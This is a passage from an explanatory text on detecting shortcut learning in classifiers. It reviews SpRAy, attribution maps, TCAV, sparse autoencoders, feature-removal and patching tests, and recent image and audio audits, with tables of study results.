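They had found the tag by looking at individual maps, which takes too long for a large collection. They therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which shrinks the maps to a common size and groups similar ones for a person to inspect. For the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures, it found four groups. One group's maps highlighted a horse and rider, and another's highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two highlighted the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones.

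These groups suggest that any of several features can trigger the label. A classifier that used only the tag would miss about four fifths of the horses, so a disjunction such as "horse, source tag or riding equipment" fits better than "source tag" alone. The researchers confirmed the tag's effect by editing images, but the maps are the only evidence about the hurdles.

SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the neural network that people had missed when they inspected its maps for all 20 classes. The network accepted only square images, so the developers had padded the others at the edges. In aeroplane pictures, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding method strongly affected the output.

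*Software for dataset-wide XAI* recreates the horse analysis with public tools, so other developers can run similar checks. But a tag in a corner is an easy case. Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to sort images into groups for retraining, and found that it worked poorly when the features were complex or conflict images were very rare.

### Where the model looked and what it used there

A map shows where the evidence was, but not which property of that place mattered. Hiding the snow in a photograph also hides its whiteness, brightness and smooth texture. LIME's map would look the same whichever of these the classifier used. LRP has the same limitation, because the pixels that show the snow are also the bright pixels.

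Some image properties have no particular location. *Why Should I Trust You?* gives the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so a list of visible and hidden regions cannot explain the output.

An attribution map can't settle whether the label "wolf" means *snow* or *pale area*, but it can help a developer choose an edit to test, such as darkening the snow while keeping its texture. If this changed the output, brightness would be a better explanation than texture.

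### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

In the husky study, most of the students recognised the cue once they had the maps. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations work as well when the user doesn't know what to look for.

They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In each dataset, they added a signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They then added the same signal to images that the trained model had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% switched to the class linked to the signal, they counted the model as relying on the signal. They treated a model as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every signal and class.

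Adebayo and colleagues compared four kinds of gradient-based map with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. They count similarity scores of 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and scores above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range of scores across the four methods for images containing the tag.

| Model | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the tag | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
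| Ignores the tag | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but they often highlighted it when the model ignored it too. For the dogs, the two ranges were almost the same. The maps were also poor at revealing the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

In a separate experiment, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned some participants about possible spurious signals. Different participants saw maps, scores for named concepts, the most influential training images or no explanation. The table gives the median ratings.

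| Explanation | No warning: normal model | No warning: shortcut model | Warning: normal model | Warning: shortcut model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the group that saw concept scores clearly rejected the shortcut model when given a warning, and no group did without one. The explanations still helped somewhat. People who saw any of them without a warning gave the shortcut model a neutral 3 instead of a 4, though a neutral rating would not necessarily stop a release.

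Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) that the similarity scores were hard to interpret. Their artificial "maps" of pure noise still scored 0.965 on the measure for known signals, compared with 1.000 for ideal maps. They proposed instead to measure how accurately a second classifier can predict from an explanation whether a model uses a shortcut.

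For each kind of planted signal, they trained 100 models with the shortcut and 100 without it on simple pictures of shapes. The second classifier learned from the explanations of 70 models of each type and was tested on the other 60 models. Its accuracy ranged from 57% to 100%, compared with 50% for guessing. With attribution maps, its accuracy was 72% to 83% on one dataset and 99% to 100% on the other. On the second dataset, it remained almost perfect even when the pictures lacked the signal and came from classes unrelated to it, although people could see no sign of the shortcut in those maps.

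The two papers are compatible, because maps can contain information about a shortcut that people can't recognise. However, the second classifier learned from 140 models whose status was known, including 70 with the shortcut it had to detect. A developer with one model and an unknown cue has no such examples.

The method in *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) needs fewer examples. For classifiers that combine images and text, it measures how much each prediction depends on each input and flags predictions where the balance is unusual compared with a reference set. At one threshold, it flagged every test case with a planted image shortcut and 73.8% of those with a text shortcut, with no false alarms. A stricter search for text shortcuts found 81.0% but also flagged 4.4% of normal cases in one dataset and 6.7% in the other. The reference sets of 100 or 200 examples contained only four of each shortcut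 type. The method could miss a more common shortcut, because if 95% of the wolves in a reference set stood on snow, relying on snow would not look unusual.

### Directions for named concepts

The concept scores in the user study came from TCAV, which tests whether a network's output is sensitive to a concept that a person has chosen. To test for snow, a developer collects pictures with and without snow and records the network's internal features for each. A linear classifier trained to separate the two sets gives a direction in the feature space that represents snow. The developer then checks, for each of a set of wolf pictures, whether moving its features slightly in that direction would raise the "wolf" score. The TCAV score is the share of wolf pictures for which it would.

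In the two-weight classifier, more snow always raises the wolf score, and so does a more wolf-like shape. Both concepts would therefore have a TCAV score of 100%, although snow determines the label whenever the two point to different labels.

TCAV is better than a map at separating properties that occur in the same place, but its result depends on the example pictures. If everything white in those pictures is snow, the direction may stand for whiteness. Adding pictures of white sand and white walls to the examples without snow would make this less likely.

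The developer also has to think of the concept to test for. Adebayo and colleagues found that TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when they tested for those concepts, but not the blur. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, the scores did not differ significantly between the normal models and those with a shortcut.

### Features that a network encodes but does not use

Finding a direction for snow shows that the network encodes snow, not that its output depends on it. Suppose the last layer computes a score w·h + c, where h is the list of features for an image, w is the list of weights and c is a constant. Let v be the direction for snow, with length 1. Removing the snow component changes the features to h − (h·v)v, and changes the score by

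−(h·v) × (w·v).

The first factor measures how much snow the features encode for this image. The second measures how much the last layer uses that direction. If the second is zero, removing snow doesn't change the score, even if a researcher can easily detect snow in the features. Last-layer retraining uses this difference by changing w without changing h.

Delzer and Bender describe a correction method that removes a cue's direction in this way. The method can also remove useful information. If most of the snow pictures used to find the direction contained wolves, the direction may partly represent wolves, and removing it would also weaken the network's response to the animal.

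### Searching for features without naming them

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's internal activity from a few active features, without needing a list of concepts from the user. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), which studies false alarms about hazards on construction sites, used one to examine a vision-language model. For an activity vector of D numbers, the autoencoder computed 4D new features, kept the 32 largest and set the others to zero. It then rebuilt the original vector from those 32. Training minimised the squared difference between the two vectors.

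Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to respond to something more specific than an ordinary unit does. Researchers usually interpret a feature by looking at the pictures that activate it most. If these all show snow, the researchers might call it a snow feature.

Like an interpretation of a map, that name could be wrong because the pictures may also share whiteness or a winter landscape. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) notes that such tests often need pictures that isolate a single attribute. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that even a very consistent set of top pictures may not show that the feature affects the output. To find out, researchers have to change the feature and measure what happens.

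### Removing features from the network

Chen, Li and Peng (2026) ran such a test on vision transformers in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*. They used cross-layer transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce the network's computations across several layers. The transcoders' weights show which features tend to strengthen others, such as a fur texture that strengthens "four-legged animal", which then strengthens "dog".

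For each of 50 ImageNet classes, the researchers picked the ten features with the strongest links to the class and replaced their values with averages. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen features.

| Network | Original accuracy | Random features removed | Top ten features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60% | 66% | 22% |
| DINO | 76% | 73% | 62% |
| Ordinary vision transformer | 70% | 66% | 44% |

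The selected features clearly affected the output, much more in CLIP than in DINO, a network trained without labels. But this does not show which were shortcuts, because removing a snow feature could lower accuracy on ordinary photographs just as removing a fur feature would. Chen and colleagues propose finding shortcuts automatically by comparing how strongly two features are linked with how often they are active together. They also report an 11.0% improvement over existing methods on Waterbirds after intervening on the features behind biased predictions. A person still has to decide whether a feature belongs to the intended task.

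A removal test can also miss a cue that the network uses. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) compared a network's activity on an image with its activity on a copy without the cue. One layer at a time, they replaced the activity at the cue's original location with the activity from the copy and measured how much of the cue's effect on the output this removed.

Suppose deleting the snow from a photograph lowers the "wolf" score from 5 to 1. If replacing the activity at an early layer lowers the score to 1.2, the replacement removes 3.8 of the 4 points, or 95% of the effect. If the same replacement at a late layer lowers the score only to 4.6, it removes 10%. The network depends on the snow equally in both cases, but by the late layer the information has spread to other locations.

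Wang and Lu found this pattern across several datasets and types of network. The information spread while a local replacement still worked, but in later layers the replacement stopped working. A researcher who tests only a late layer could wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the cue.

### Recent audits of images and sound

Achara and colleagues published a method in August 2026 for detecting several patterns of shortcut use in one dataset. All the patterns concern a single attribute the auditor already suspects, such as the background or the patient's sex. Besides the model under audit, the method requires a reference model trained for the same task on balanced data and a model trained to predict the attribute.

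For each image, the method compares the three models' attribution maps. A region counts towards the shortcut if the audited model's map matches the attribute model's map there in a way that the reference model's map doesn't explain. It counts towards the task if the audited model's map matches the reference model's map in a way that the attribute model's map doesn't explain. The method then groups images with similar patterns.

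The researchers introduced strong correlations into five datasets. On chest radiographs where a patient's sex predicted fluid around the lungs, the shortcut patterns centred on the breast shadow or areas below the lungs, while the task patterns highlighted the lungs. In one group of celebrity photographs, the classifier got the hair colour wrong in nine of the ten most typical images, and nine of the ten showed men.

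They also tested whether the regions affected the output. The next table shows the results for a vision transformer on their version of Waterbirds. The gap is the difference in accuracy between the combinations of bird and background on which the model was most and least accurate. At the start, the gap was 41.6 percentage points and overall accuracy was 81.4%.

| Intervention | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in gap (points) |
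|---|---|---|
| Hide task regions | −18.5 | +40.3 |
| Hide random regions | −2.6 | +12.3 |
| Hide shortcut regions | +1.1 | +0.9 |
| Weaken shortcut features and strengthen task features inside the network | +3.7 | −9.7 |
| The same, then weaken shortcut features in four more rounds | +4.5 | −17.7 |

Hiding the shortcut regions did not reduce the gap, perhaps because the mask covered only an eighth of the picture and left much of the background visible. Changing the internal features worked better but still left a gap of about 24 points, compared with 6 points for the reference model. A developer with enough balanced data to train a reference model might therefore do better to release that model.

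In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (September 2026) tested a method that doesn't require researchers to suspect a particular cue in advance. They divided recordings into pieces a tenth of a second long, masked some of them and fitted a model to the classifier's outputs, much as LIME does with images. They kept the most important tenth of each recording and had six audio-language models describe it. A language model then condensed the descriptions of 30 recordings per class into five concepts, and the researchers kept those that at least three of the six audio models supported.

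They trained one classifier for each of five pairs of sounds, using recordings in which the target always occurred with a particular cue. They counted a shortcut as learned if the classifier performed significantly worse on recordings without the cue. In the table, recall is the average of the share of target recordings that the classifier labelled correctly and the share of other recordings that it labelled correctly.

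| Target and cue | Recall with cue | Recall without cue | Concept found for the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | "Laughter" |
| Car and male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | "Male speech" |
| Liquid and female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | "Speaking" |
| Bird and wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | "Continuous sound" |
| Dog and clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | none |

The classifiers learned four of the shortcuts, and the method specifically identified three of them. It detected the fourth, wind, only as a "continuous sound", which a developer could identify by listening to the recordings. It raised no false alarms for the dog classifier or for five classifiers trained on recordings without the cues.

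The method raised no false alarms partly because of how it was scored. A classifier without a planted shortcut passed if the concepts the method produced included its target, even if they also included unexpected ones. For applause, the method also produced "beep", "explosion" and "crowd noise". Bolaños and colleagues attribute "explosion" to a misdescription of the applause, but half of the 30 applause recordings also had music labels, and music that cut off abruptly could sound like a beep. A developer who didn't know which cues to expect would have to investigate all three concepts.

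The descriptions also leave some uncertainty about which property the classifier used. The description "speaking" doesn't show whether the liquid classifier responded to women's voices or to any voice. Testing it on recordings of men speaking, with no sound of liquid, would help distinguish the two.
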